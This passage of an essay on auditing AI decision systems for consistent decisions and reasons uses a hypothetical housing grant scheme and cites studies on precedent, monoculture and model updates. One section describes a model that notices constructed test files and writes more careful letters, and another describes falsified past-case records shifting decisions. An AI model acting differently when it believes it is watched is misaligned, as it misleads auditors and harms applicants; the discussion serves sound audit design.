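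High percentages can also mislead. In data about customers leaving a phone company, a different method of guessing the directions raised consistency from 59.2% to 95.6%. But it also raised the number of landmarks, which are cases whose result no other case determines, from 1,259 to 6,009 out of 7,010. This left few opportunities for cases to contradict each other. An auditor who reports a percentage should also report how many comparisons it is based on.

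Sometimes an inconsistency reveals a factor that nobody had listed. COMPAS recommends a level of supervision from 1 to 4, based mainly on its risk scores. These recommendations were 81% consistent with the raw scores but 100% consistent with the same scores sorted into ten bands. This should be impossible, because sorting people into bands makes more of them comparable and so can only add conflicts. Van Woerkom found that this happened because the company behind COMPAS ranks people against different reference populations, or norm groups. One person with a raw score of 0.11 was in the eighth band, while another with 0.14 was in the seventh. The company does not publish the groups, but van Woerkom partly reconstructed them and found at least three for the general reoffending score. Some were more than 99.5% male, although the reconstruction used no data on anyone's sex.

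### Reading the facts and the reasons

Once the list is fixed, someone has to read each file and record which factors are present. This is slow for thousands of files, so an auditor might use a second AI model. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) had AI models label short passages with 26 factors from trade secret law. Human review confirmed the labels on 217 of 220 passages.

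Real files are harder to label than these passages, which AI models wrote to express one factor each in two to four sentences. The researchers had also already discarded passages whose labels did not fit. A simple program that counted words and word pairs could tell the passages apart almost perfectly, so the task may have required little understanding. Some of the 26 factors involve fine distinctions, such as whether a competitor *could* have worked out a secret by taking the product apart or actually did so. A housing file might require a similar distinction if it contains an email in which a landlord talks about selling, which is not an eviction notice.

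If the reader gets each factor right 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all four right in both files of a pair only about 85% of the time (0.98⁸). In an audit of 200 pairs, about 30 would contain at least one error. If applicants ticked the factors on a form themselves, some of these errors would be avoided, but officers would have to check the answers.

The stated reason is probably harder to record reliably than the facts. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) reports that DeepSeek answered the same 44 questions about one research paper eight times. On a scale where 1 means identical, the answers had an average similarity of 0.66. Answers about what data the paper used scored 0.75, while answers to questions that asked for an explanation varied more. An auditor could therefore accept one reading of whether Ben has a child, but should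 have two people or several runs decide which considerations his letter ranks above others. Each record also needs the date and the versions of the model and its instructions.

### Finding pairs and allowing for chance

Four factors that are each present or absent can combine in only 16 ways, so a scheme with thousands of applicants will contain many pairs of real cases that match on all four. Longer lists of factors produce fewer matches, so the auditor may have to construct some pairs by copying a file and changing the name, the street and the order of the papers.

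If the model can tell that a constructed file is a test, it may write a more careful letter than it would for a real applicant, and the audit will then overstate its consistency. Round numbers, tidy spelling and two hundred near-identical applications in one afternoon could all reveal the test. It is safer to edit real files lightly and mix them in with ordinary work. The auditor can also compare real pairs with constructed ones. If 15% of real pairs conflict but only 5% of constructed pairs do, the lower figure is not a reliable guide to what applicants receive. Searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested may also help, although finding none is only weak evidence that the model didn't notice the test.

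Even a perfectly matched pair can get different decisions by chance. Suppose the auditor has 200 like pairs, with no file in more than one pair, and the model grants each application with probability 0.9. Like two runs of Ana's file, a pair will then disagree 18% of the time. So:

expected disagreements = 200 × 0.18 = 36

standard deviation = √(200 × 0.18 × 0.82) ≈ 5.4

The standard deviation measures how far the count typically falls from 36. Fifty disagreements would be (50 − 36) / 5.4, or about 2.6, standard deviations above 36. Chance alone would produce a count that high in fewer than one audit in a hundred. Some feature outside the list, such as the street or the order of the papers, is probably affecting decisions. Misread facts could also account for some of the extra 14 disagreements, so the auditor should reread the 100 files in those 50 pairs before attributing them to the model.

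The figure of 36 holds only if every application has the same 90% chance of success. Suppose instead that four-fifths of applications are certain to succeed and the rest have a 50% chance. The overall grant rate is still 90%, but only the uncertain applications can produce disagreements by chance, and they do so half the time. The auditor should then expect 200 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 20 disagreements. A count of 36, which looked normal before, would be 3.8 standard deviations too high.

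Unless all applications have the same chance of being granted, the overall grant rate overstates how much disagreement is due to luck, and this error always favours the model. The auditor therefore has to rerun individual applications and see how often each one's result changes.

Reruns also help the auditor assess individual pairs, since a count of 50 disagreements does not show which ones arose by chance. If the model grants one application in 18 of 20 runs and the matching application in 10 of 20, the gap is about 2.8 standard deviations. Among 200 pairs, a gap that large should appear by chance about once, so the auditor should repeat the test on any pair that stands out.

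Stable decisions are not evidence of good reasons. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of models answering medical questions, found that models tended to score lower on its measure of faithfulness where they gave the same answer more consistently (a correlation of −0.47). A model that always takes the same shortcut will pass step 4.

### Comparing the reasons

Some researchers measure consistency by how similar two explanations are. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tests whether one model's short comments on an item can be used to identify another model's comments on the same item. Its baseline is how well the test works between two runs of the same model. An auditor needs a similar baseline for reasons as well as decisions, because two letters about the same unchanged file may already conflict.

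But comparing how similar the reasons are is a poor substitute for checking what they commit the authority to. "A child outweighs the savings" and "the savings outweigh a child" use almost the same words but contradict each other. Different reasons can also be compatible. In the medical study, pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only about 9% of the concepts they cited. Two doctors might diagnose the same illness from different symptoms without contradicting each other.

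*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) proposes a measure that estimates how much each part of the input contributed to a model's output, then compares these estimates between inputs that received the same label. The measure doesn't depend on what the model writes, and it could expose a model that relies on the postcode in one file and the eviction notice in the next. However, it compares only cases with the same result, so it could not compare Ben with someone the authority refused.

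The reason model gives the auditor a more exact test. Each letter ranks one set of factors above another. With two factors on each side, there are three possible sets for a grant and three against, so the authority has only nine comparisons to settle. A program can count the letters on each side of each comparison. If 140 letters rank a child above savings and 12 rank savings above a child, the auditor has found a conflict without matching applicants. The method becomes harder with longer lists, since ten factors on each side would produce more than a million comparisons, and no letter would address most of them.

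Suppose that the program flags the letters below and that the model refused both Grace and Hugo only because of their savings. As before, f1 is an eviction notice, f2 is a child, a1 is savings, a2 is a refused offer, and < means "is outweighed by".

| Letters | Decisions | Rankings in the letters | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | Both granted | {a1} < {f2}, and {f2} < {a1} in a passing remark | Conflict in the reasons only |
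| Ana and Dev | Granted, refused | {a1} < {f2}, and {f1, f2} < {a1, a2} | Valid distinction |
| Ben and Grace | Granted, refused | {a1} < {f1}, and {f1} < {a1} | Conflict that cost Grace a grant |
| Ben and Hugo | Granted, refused | {a1} < {f1}, and {f1} < {a1} | Permissible refusal, wrong reason |
| Ana and the March applicant | Granted, refused | Opposite rankings, with the change stated | Explained departure |

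An auditor who compared only decisions would have missed Ana and Ben and treated the other four pairs alike. The reasons show that the authority has nothing to correct in Dev's case or the March applicant's. Hugo needs a new letter but not a new decision, because Dev's refusal supports refusing him. Grace needs both unless someone can distinguish her case from Ben's. Ana's and Ben's cases can't be distinguished, because they match on every factor.

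An AI grader could do this sorting, but most of its flags may be wrong. Suppose it reads 10,000 pairs of letters, of which 100 really conflict. If it catches 90% of the conflicts and wrongly flags 5% of the other pairs, it will flag 90 real conflicts and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its flags will be correct. The grader is still worth using, since a person can read 585 pairs much more easily than 10,000. To find out how many conflicts it misses, the auditor can add letters that are known to conflict. Even a grader from a different company is not fully independent, because models can share preferences, as they did when marking the Thai bar exam.

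### Asking for a distinction and testing it

The auditor can now show the model Ben's and Grace's files and ask what relevant difference justifies refusing her. The model will almost certainly find one. Suppose it answers that Ben had a child and Grace does not. This is true, and having a child is on the authority's list, but the model may have produced this reason only when the auditor asked.

The auditor can test this answer by changing the files, just as with the reason in a letter. If the child made the difference, adding a child to Grace's file should turn most of the refusals into grants, and removing the child from Ben's file should turn most of the grants into refusals. The auditor can also look for earlier applicants who had an eviction notice and savings but no child. If the model usually gave them grants, the explanation fails, and the auditor doesn't need to run the model again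 to show it.

Passing these tests shows that the difference affects the model's decisions, but not that it should affect them. Adding the street name to Ben's file might change the decision too. Relying on the child would also narrow the reason given in Ben's letter, and the authority should narrow it only by announcing a change of policy.

Unsupervised models are poorly suited to deciding whether a difference between cases matters, because Zhang and colleagues found that models rarely identified every significant distinction. A longer analysis is not a sign of a better one, either. On the intermediate task, working out how a given distinction could be used in argument, GPT-5 wrote about 45% more reasoning when it was wrong than when it was right.

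The same experiment suggests an alternative, because an ordinary program had worked out the correct answers. The program used a diagram that linked each factor to broader concerns and showed whether anything else made up for a difference. The housing authority could draw a small diagram of this kind, with "about to lose their home" and "able to pay for somewhere else" as two of the concerns. People would still make the value judgements, but only once, in advance, and the program would apply them to every pair in the same way.

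### Correcting the conflict

If no distinction between the cases justifies the different rankings, somebody has to decide which ranking is right. Computer scientists face a similar problem when a dataset contains matching cases with different outcomes. *Technical Report on the Learning of Case Relevance in Case-Based Reasoning* (2023) compares several ways of preparing such data, including removing every conflicting pair and keeping the most common outcome.

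The authority should choose the ranking itself and write it into the guidance, rather than remove the conflicting letters or follow the majority. Removing the letters would destroy the evidence of the problem, along with precedents that applicants might rely on. If the authority followed the majority, a child would outweigh savings because 140 letters happened to rank them that way, and the model's habits would become the authority's policy. The count is still useful, especially as evidence of what applicants have come to expect.

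The authority then has to change the model's instructions or training, reopen decisions like Grace's, and run the audit again. The second audit should include new pairs as well as the old ones, because the correction may fix only the examples that prompted it. If the authority deliberately abandons the older ranking, it should record the date and its reasons so that the next auditor does not count every earlier letter as a conflict.

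### Which precedents does a model rely on?

Comparing letters shows whether later decisions fit earlier ones, but not whether the earlier ones influenced them. Valvoda and Cotterell (2024), in *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, tried to measure that influence. They trained four models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights to predict which rights the court would find a state had violated, then estimated how much each training case affected each prediction. Retraining the model without each case in turn would have taken too long with over 8,000 cases, so they used a mathematical approximation.

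They compared these influences with the way judges use precedent. They counted an earlier case as applied if its result matched the new case's, and as distinguished if it did not. The strongest correlation was only 0.18 (0 means no association and 1 a perfect one), for applied cases in which claims under the same articles of the human rights convention had succeeded. For distinguished cases, the correlation never exceeded 0.02.

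The 0.18 correlation overstates how closely the models match the judges, because it covers every earlier case about the same articles, whether or not the judge mentioned it. For the cases that judges cited, no correlation was higher than 0.013. More accurate models did not match the judges more closely either. The most accurate model had an overall correlation of 0.085, and the least accurate had 0.137.

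These models were small, older classifiers that produced no reasons, so the results are weak evidence about current language models. Citations are also an imperfect record of what influenced a judge. But the study shows that a system can predict outcomes reasonably well while using past cases very differently from a court. An auditor of a commercial model could rarely repeat the study, because the method requires the training data and access to the model's internal workings. An auditor can more easily put past cases into the model's input, change them, and see how the output changes.

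### Giving the decision-maker past cases

An authority might also try to prevent conflicts by showing its model relevant past decisions. Some AI researchers already favour guiding models by examples. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), they argue that people can often agree about what an AI system should do in a particular case even when they cannot agree on a general principle. A collection of agreed cases can then guide the system in more detail than a list of principles would.

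*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) is the most developed test of this idea for decisions. In its method, a program retrieves past cases whose text resembles that of the new case. The decision-maker, either a person or a language model, then adopts each one as a precedent or rejects it because of an important difference. The recorded decisions in the adopted cases determine the new decision.

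They tried it on two tasks. One was deciding whether to keep or remove comments in three Reddit communities. The other was rating the toxicity of social media posts on a five-point scale, as members of two different groups would see them. The 95 human participants and the language models worked from either up to 15 past cases or written rules. A decision counted as accurate if it matched the group's recorded judgement.

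In four of the five groups, past cases led to significantly more accurate decisions than rules did, by 16 to 23 percentage points for people and 21 to 33 for language models. The exception was a Reddit community where users ask whether they behaved badly in a personal conflict. Chen and Zhang suspect that its moderators are so lenient in unclear cases that precedents help less.

The gains depended on making the precedents binding. After marking the cases, the human participants also made a decision of their own, free of any constraint. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly better than decisions based on rules. In the exceptional community, only the free decisions were better. The researchers did not test free decisions with language models.

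The method requires the housing authority's decision-makers to mark which cases apply but not to explain why, so an auditor can see that Ben's decision followed Ana's but not which factor made their cases alike. Ben would get his grant, but the letters could still contradict each other. Retrieval by similar wording might also rank applicants from the same street above those with the same factors. Since the method treats past decisions as correct, it will repeat any that were mistaken.

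### When the recorded decision does the work

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, tested how past cases affect a language model's decisions. They gave models a written policy, a request for a refund or similar payment, and three past cases that were near-copies of the request with a few details changed. Most of the requests were close calls, which the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. The researchers then switched the decisions recorded for the past cases and kept all the facts the same.

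In one example, a customer wanted a refund for a computer game after an update removed a feature the seller had advertised. The customer had bought the game nine days earlier and played it for three hours. The policy guaranteed refunds only for under two hours of play and left other requests to discretion. DeepSeek denied the request all six times when the three past cases ended in "deny", and approved it all six times when the same cases ended in "approve". It explained one approval by saying the complaint was valid "as in similar past cases".

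Switching the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised approvals by 42 percentage points for DeepSeek and 33 for GPT-5.6 Luna, across 65 requests under nine policies based on real ones. A model that copies recorded decisions this readily could do very well in an audit that compares pairs of similar cases, because it would repeat both good and bad decisions.

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When DeepSeek saw past cases without their decisions, it approved 59% of requests if those cases deserved denial, but only 33% if they deserved approval. A customer who had played for three hours may look worse next to one who had played for 40 minutes. The effect was about as large for requests that human judges thought deserved approval as for those they thought did not, which is some reason to doubt that it was a sensible inference. The housing model might similarly become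 stricter with Grace after seeing several applicants who had children as well as eviction notices, even though their grants should not count against her.

Recorded decisions influenced approvals mainly when the past cases closely resembled the new request. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, switching their decisions moved approvals by only 9 points, while the effect of the facts remained large. An auditor should therefore change the decisions and the facts separately, and use the kind of past cases that the system would retrieve.

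Yao and colleagues also tested whether an AI checker could protect a model from false records. They reversed a quarter of the decisions in a store of past cases. This shifted DeepSeek's decisions toward the false records by 18 points when the reversed cases were chosen at random, and by 40 points when they were the cases most likely to be retrieved. When a model decided each past case again from its facts before DeepSeek saw it, the shift ranged from −2 to 10 points.

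However, the checker made mistakes of its own, and it missed the researchers' target of cutting the shift by 70% on a measure that also counted these. Even when all the records were correct, adding a checker changed 22% to 30% of decisions, compared with 15% when the researchers repeated the same run. That increase was clear for only one of the four versions they tried.

An authority that shows its model past letters will probably need people to check at least some of them. They could start with the landmarks and the letters the system retrieves most often, since a mistake in either can affect many later applicants.

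## Should the standard for AI differ from the one for judges and agencies?

A housing authority that shows its model past letters is using them much as a court uses precedent. The legal researcher Nicholas Caputo thinks models resemble judges in a more basic way. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, he argues that legal theory and alignment, the effort to make AI models follow human requests and values, both try to control how powerful decision-makers will act in situations nobody foresaw.

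### Training data as precedent

In Caputo's account, a language model finds patterns in its training data and extends them to a new prompt, much as a judge does with past decisions in a new case. When past decisions support several answers equally well, the judge chooses between them by considering justice or policy. Developers have a similar problem because the model's most probable answer may be harmful or unfair, and they address it through further training.

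Caputo compares two ways of guiding AI models to two theories of legal reasoning. In Constitutional AI, developers write a set of principles, and a model uses them to grade answers during training. The AI company Anthropic drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights for the principles it published in 2023. Caputo likens this method to Ronald Dworkin's theory, in which an ideal judge called Hercules uses general principles to choose among the interpretations that fit past decisions. The other method guides models with a collection of decided cases, which Caputo likens to Cass Sunstein's account of analogy. That account relies on people agreeing about a result without agreeing on the theory behind it.

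For the emergency grants, a principle might require the model to protect children without settling whether having a child outweighs having £4,000 in savings. A set of cases would show that Ana got a grant but not which factor decided it. Caputo argues that rules and cases depend on each other. A ban on vehicles in a park is unclear until examples show what counts as a vehicle, and examples are of little use until a rule identifies the features that matter. He suggests that AI could draft rules and cases that illustrate them, and people could then respond to both. Models trained on the results would learn which cases are alike and which features make them alike.

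### Where the comparison fails

Precedent sometimes obliges a judge to follow a decision she disagrees with, and lawyers can identify that decision and argue about it. Training data only makes some answers more probable than others, so nobody at the authority could name a document that settled Ben's case. The data can include overruled judgments, dissents and bloggers' opinions of both, and nothing obliges the model to give the most weight to the highest court.

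Caputo limits his comparison to common law countries, but he mentions the civil law doctrine of *jurisprudence constante*, under which something like precedent emerges only after a long series of similar decisions. This doctrine fits training data better, since a model usually learns from many similar examples. Caputo calls a model's answer "a kind of holding", but a single letter like Ana's does not become a precedent immediately, as a judge's holding can.

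Eric Posner identified another difference in the lecture that the University of Chicago Law School summarised. He said that AI systems learn the "official story" of law, meaning the formal reasoning in published opinions, without the motives and pressures that also shape decisions. A model can reproduce the style of a judgment without working within a hierarchy of courts or responding to political and social pressure, as judges do. Caputo's comparison is therefore a good reason to want principled decisions from AI, but it does not show that a model's reasons bind it the way a judge's do.

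### Arguments for a stricter standard

A model is much easier to test than a judge. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied about 4.2 million job applications screened by algorithms from one company, pymetrics, which scored people on how they played online games. The algorithms always gave the same score for the same play, so the researchers could calculate how each of 3.4 million applicants would have scored for any of the 1,746 positions. Each applicant would have received a recommendation from at least one algorithm, although many received none for the jobs they had applied for. No one could run that experiment with human managers. A language model's answers vary, so testing it takes several runs per file, but it can still decide Ben's case twenty times in an afternoon.

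How much checking is reasonable depends partly on how much effort it takes, though ease alone does not create a duty. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of new doctors, who have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues. Experienced doctors do not, because they make fewer mistakes and their time is worth more. If checking a model takes very little effort, an overseer can reasonably ask for checks that would be excessive for a person.

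However, testing is easy only for someone with access to the model and good records. Doshi-Velez and colleagues also warn that demanding too many explanations could burden small companies and lead them to sell models that are easy to explain but less accurate. These problems are a reason to require more testing of AI systems that decide on grants than of those in toasters, and to place the duty to test on the authority instead of the applicant.

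Another argument for strictness is that one system decides many cases. Sir David Calcutt and Lord Brennan made different deductions from two prisoners' compensation because they were two people with different opinions. The authority cannot defend Ana's and Ben's letters that way. But an authority that sends 10,000 letters will probably contradict itself somewhere, so it could not comply with a ban on all conflicts. Doshi-Velez and colleagues suggest that regulators could require a system to be explainable some proportion of the time, or in certain kinds of case. An auditor could set a similar target for consistency. But the target would not help Grace if hers was one of the few wrongful refusals it allowed, so she would also need a right to have her case reopened.

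The third argument is that oaths and professional criticism hold judges, but not models, accountable. The law also excuses some people from giving reasons, on grounds that do not apply to AI. Juries, for example, give no reasons partly because public accountability might push them towards popular but legally wrong verdicts. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think AI systems do not need this protection because social pressure does not affect them.

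The authority remains accountable for whatever its model writes, so someone can be ordered to correct a mistake. But this accountability does not help an officer who signs two hundred drafts a day understand why the model wrote them. Testing the model can partly make up for this lack of understanding.

### The same standard

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists convened at Harvard, recommended that AI should, for now, meet a standard of explanation similar to the one for people. This would prevent officials from using AI systems to avoid explaining their decisions. It would also spare developers the expense of producing explanations that the law would not require from a person.

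They held that an explanation should answer at least one of three questions:

- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed it?
- Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or different-looking cases the same one?

The last question is about consistency. In their example, a bank may properly base a loan decision on income, but applicants could not predict or trust its decisions if it gave income different weight in similar cases.

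The group also described three conditions for expecting an explanation: the decision must affect someone else, there must be some use in knowing about a mistake, and there must be some reason to suspect one. The last condition is a problem for Carla, because neither Ana's letter nor Ben's would prompt anyone to ask when read alone. If the authority waited for a complaint, as it might with a human officer, it could miss a conflict that a program would find in seconds.

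Technology has also changed since 2017, when Doshi-Velez and colleagues compared explanations from people and AI systems. They thought people could explain a decision afterwards but might do so inaccurately. They thought AI systems would have to be designed from the start to give explanations, but could then keep exact records, free of human cognitive biases. A language model can now explain any decision on request, but its explanation may be as unreliable as a person's. Exact records of its inputs and outputs do not show whether the explanation reflects how the model reached the decision.

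The group's proposed test still works, and it resembles the later experiments in which readers used explanations to predict a model's answers. Let ŷ(x) be the system's decision on file x, and let ỹ(x) be the decision that the explanation predicts. The explanation is locally faithful if

ỹ(x′) = ŷ(x′) for every file x′ that differs slightly from x

Ana's letter predicts that she would still get a grant without her eviction notice. If the authority removes the notice from her file and the model then denies the grant, the letter fails the test. The formula covers only similar files because an explanation of one case may not extend to a very different one. For example, an explanation of how doctors treated a frail elderly patient may not apply to a young patient with cancer.

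Later writers disagree about what equal treatment requires. Jones and Ünel expect American courts to judge the finished text of a regulation, whether a person or an AI wrote it, while Ascher and Lewis would make agencies explain how they used the AI. Posner's doubt that a model's reasons motivate its decisions supports Ascher and Lewis's view. A judge, an officer and a model can have the same duty to give consistent reasons, but an overseer may need different evidence that each has met it. A judge's colleagues can question her about her reasons, and a higher court can correct them. For a model, the best available evidence comes from changing the case files and comparing the letters it writes.

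### The same error for everyone

Some critics worry that AI will be too consistent. In 2022, the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman warned of "algorithmic leviathans", single systems that make decisions across a whole sector. An applicant rejected because of one employer's foolish rule can try another employer, but if all employers use the same algorithm, its mistakes may get the applicant rejected everywhere. Creel and Hellman proposed making it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate hiring or lending.

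There is evidence that this happens. In the pymetrics data, Bommasani and colleagues found that the algorithms rejected 4% of people who applied for ten positions from all ten. The average rejection rate was 41.8%, so if the decisions had been independent, only about one such applicant in 6,000 would have been rejected from all ten (0.418¹⁰). Some of the gap may reflect real differences between applicants. But when the researchers examined an earlier study of 83,000 applications to large American firms, they found that the share of applicants rejected everywhere was close to what independent decisions would produce.

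It is less clear how much variety would help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated firms that used language models to choose whom to interview. Many more applicants were rejected by every firm when all the firms used the same model, but using different models from the same company made only a small difference. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) reported less reassuring results from its hiring tests, in which 17.3% of applicants were rejected everywhere. The rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups. It was 5.6% for base models, which have not had the later training that turns them into assistants. That training improved the models' choices, but it also seems to have given them shared biases.

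Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that a shared algorithm does not reduce the number of jobs. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates. If both use the same ranking, a given candidate comes last in two of the six possible rankings and gets no job. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 combinations and the candidate gets no job in 12 of them, so the chance is one in three either way. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when a single algorithm produces every result.

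This reply applies to a scheme with a fixed number of grants, but not to one that pays everyone who qualifies, where each wrongful refusal reduces the number of people who get help. Even so, uniform errors need not outnumber scattered ones. Suppose human officers wrongly refuse 20 of 100 deserving applicants roughly at random, while a model wrongly refuses 20 because they all care for elderly parents. The carers are worse off in one respect, since applying again will not help them. But an auditor is more likely to notice the pattern, and one change to the model's instructions could correct all 20 decisions.

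Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that a single system wastes information. Several independent judgements combined can be more accurate than a single judgement that is better than any one of them. When human officers disagree about carers, their disagreement shows that the guidance is unclear, and that sign is lost if one model always refuses them. One answer is to combine several models into a single system. Hedden and Raghavan think this could do at least as well as using the models separately, but they are unsure whether it is practical.

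None of these objections requires one authority to treat like applicants differently. Creel would have individual firms add some randomness to their screening, so that the same people are not rejected everywhere. Neighbouring councils could get a similar benefit by choosing different models or policies, with each still treating its own applicants consistently.

### Discretion and mercy

Posner and Saran question whether following rules strictly is a virtue. In their war crimes experiment, GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy for the defendant, while experienced judges did the opposite. Even when the researchers asked the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule, or told it outright to consider sympathy, it dismissed sympathy as legally irrelevant. Law students had behaved much like GPT-4o. If experienced judges judge better than students, the model's resemblance to students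 counts against it.

A summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, which the AI model Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, suggests that judges' departures from strict rules are essential to judging. An article quoted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* leaves open whether the result is evidence of the judges' fallibility, their "superior wisdom", or perhaps both.

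A judge who responds to a sympathetic defendant may be showing mercy or may just favour likeable people, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two. One test is whether the judge would state the reason openly and apply it to the next defendant. Farid's grant, which the model based on his recovery from surgery, passes if the authority would extend the same mercy to the next applicant in his position. Reason consistency rules out mercy that the decision-maker cannot explain or would not repeat in a similar case.

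A duty to give reasons has two drawbacks. An experienced officer may sense that a refusal would be wrong before she can say why, and the duty may make her ignore that feeling. She may also hesitate to help one person if her reason would commit the authority to helping hundreds. To address the first problem, the authority could let officers overrule the model's refusals with a short, provisional reason, and later review those decisions as a group. It can reduce the second by searching its files to see how many people the reason would cover.

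Posner himself wants people to decide the closest cases. According to the University of Chicago Law School, he said in his lecture that he would rather have a person than a language model "flip the coin", because people could then argue about the result. But a decision without reasons gives people nothing to argue with, even if a person made it. A model's letter can provide reasons they can challenge, if the authority has to stand by them.

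### What people accept

Even if consistency is fair, people may dislike it when it seems mechanical. In *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI*, Schenk (2025) gives the example of a parking ticket for someone who was three minutes late after helping a friend find her keys. In an experiment with 793 students in Switzerland, both the impersonal application of rules and the ability to understand people's feelings affected whether students thought an AI should be allowed to decide criminal cases. Students who valued contact with others and social solidarity more were particularly sceptical, because they cared more about AI's lack of empathy.

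Zhang and Xu (2025), in *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that people accept consistent AI much more readily for technical work than for decisions that depend on values. They cite surveys in which 79% of lawyers used language models, but 96% of legal professionals thought letting AI represent clients in court would go too far. These figures do not isolate attitudes to consistency, since someone might object to an AI advocate because it makes mistakes or threatens their job. Their 35% figure for trust in judicial decisions is even weaker evidence, because their table describes it as trust in the judicial system.

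Other research suggests that people mainly want someone to consider their particular case. Chicago Booth's *What Would Make Americans Eat Better?* describes studies by Dietvorst and Bartels in which people disliked using algorithms for moral decisions because they expected algorithms to look only at outcomes. They expected a human to weigh values such as fairness and honesty and to judge each case individually. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports a 2024 American study in which people generally preferred human judges, although AI judges received slightly more social approval in cases about fairness. Racial and ethnic minorities also approved of AI judges more than the majority did.

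People can want both individual attention and consistent reasons. Ben can want the authority to read his whole file and to treat him as it treated Ana. The studies asked people about AI that applies rules rigidly, or about AI judges in general, so they do not show how people would react to a system that considers unusual facts and explains any difference in treatment. Public approval also cannot settle what applicants are owed. People might prefer a warm letter with an invented reason to a blunt one with the real reason, but the warm letter would be less useful to Carla.

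### When the model changes

An update can make an AI system depart from thousands of its earlier decisions at once. Suppose the authority's supplier offers a new version of the model, and the authority tests it on 2,000 old applications before switching. The new version decides 100 of them (5%) differently. These differences could be corrected errors, a change of policy or unequal treatment, and the authority can't tell which from the percentage alone.

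A higher accuracy score would not answer the question either. Suppose the supplier reports that accuracy on these files has risen from 94% to 95%. The model can only grant or refuse, so if each file has a correct answer, every changed decision either corrects a mistake or introduces one. Decisions changed on 5% of the files and accuracy rose by 1% of the files, so the update corrected mistakes in 3% and introduced mistakes in 2%. Forty people would get the wrong decision from the new version when the old one would have given them the right one.

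The authority has to examine the 100 files. It runs each one several times on both versions, compares the letters, and changes suspicious details to see which ones affect the decision. Where the two versions consistently differ, experienced officers then decide the case themselves, without knowing which version made which decision. The table shows one possible result.

| Cause of the different decision | Files | Officers agree with the new version | What kind of change it is |
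|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions vary from run to run | 30 | Not asked | Chance |
| The old version misread a fact | 30 | 28 | Error correction |
| The new version ranks savings above a child | 30 | 15 | Policy change |
| The new version reacts to an irrelevant detail | 10 | 3 | Unequal treatment |

Perry would let a later official depart from the decision in a like case only if that official is more likely to be right than the earlier one. The new version seems to pass that test overall, since the officers agreed with it in 46 of the 70 stable cases, but all of its advantage comes from reading facts correctly. It is no better than the old version at ranking a child against savings, and it does worse where it reacts to irrelevant details. The authority should therefore apply the test separately to each kind of change.

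If the old version misread a fact, the authority should accept the new decision. For example, if the old version mistook a landlord's email about selling for an eviction notice, correcting the error doesn't change how the reasons are ranked. The authority should also look for people it refused because of the same mistake.

Someone with power over policy needs to decide the files about savings. The guidance leaves this balance open, so the officers' even split may reflect their preferences rather than the chance that either version is right. Perry's test then favours the old ranking, because nothing suggests that the new version is better placed to decide. The authority can still change the ranking if it has grounds other than the model's update. *FCC v. Fox* requires an American agency to know that it is changing its policy and to have good reasons. An authority that simply installed the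 update would meet neither requirement.

No explanation could justify the decisions that depend on irrelevant details, so the supplier or the authority has to correct the model before using it. The update may have changed nothing in the 30 unstable files, because the old version could also have reached either result. The authority should clarify the guidance for such cases or have an officer decide them.

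The 1,900 unchanged decisions need checking as well. If the old version granted an application because of a child and the new one grants it because of an eviction notice, the applicant will not notice, but Carla will lose the reason that supported her claim. Comparing the rankings in both sets of letters would reveal the change in reasons before the system refuses anyone.

Nobody asks a new judge to decide all her predecessor's cases again before taking over, but the authority can have a new version of a model do this at little cost. It is therefore reasonable to require a comparison of the old and new versions before every important update. The authority should store the old version's letters and repeated runs before the supplier withdraws that version, because afterwards nobody will be able to find out how it would have decided a disputed case.
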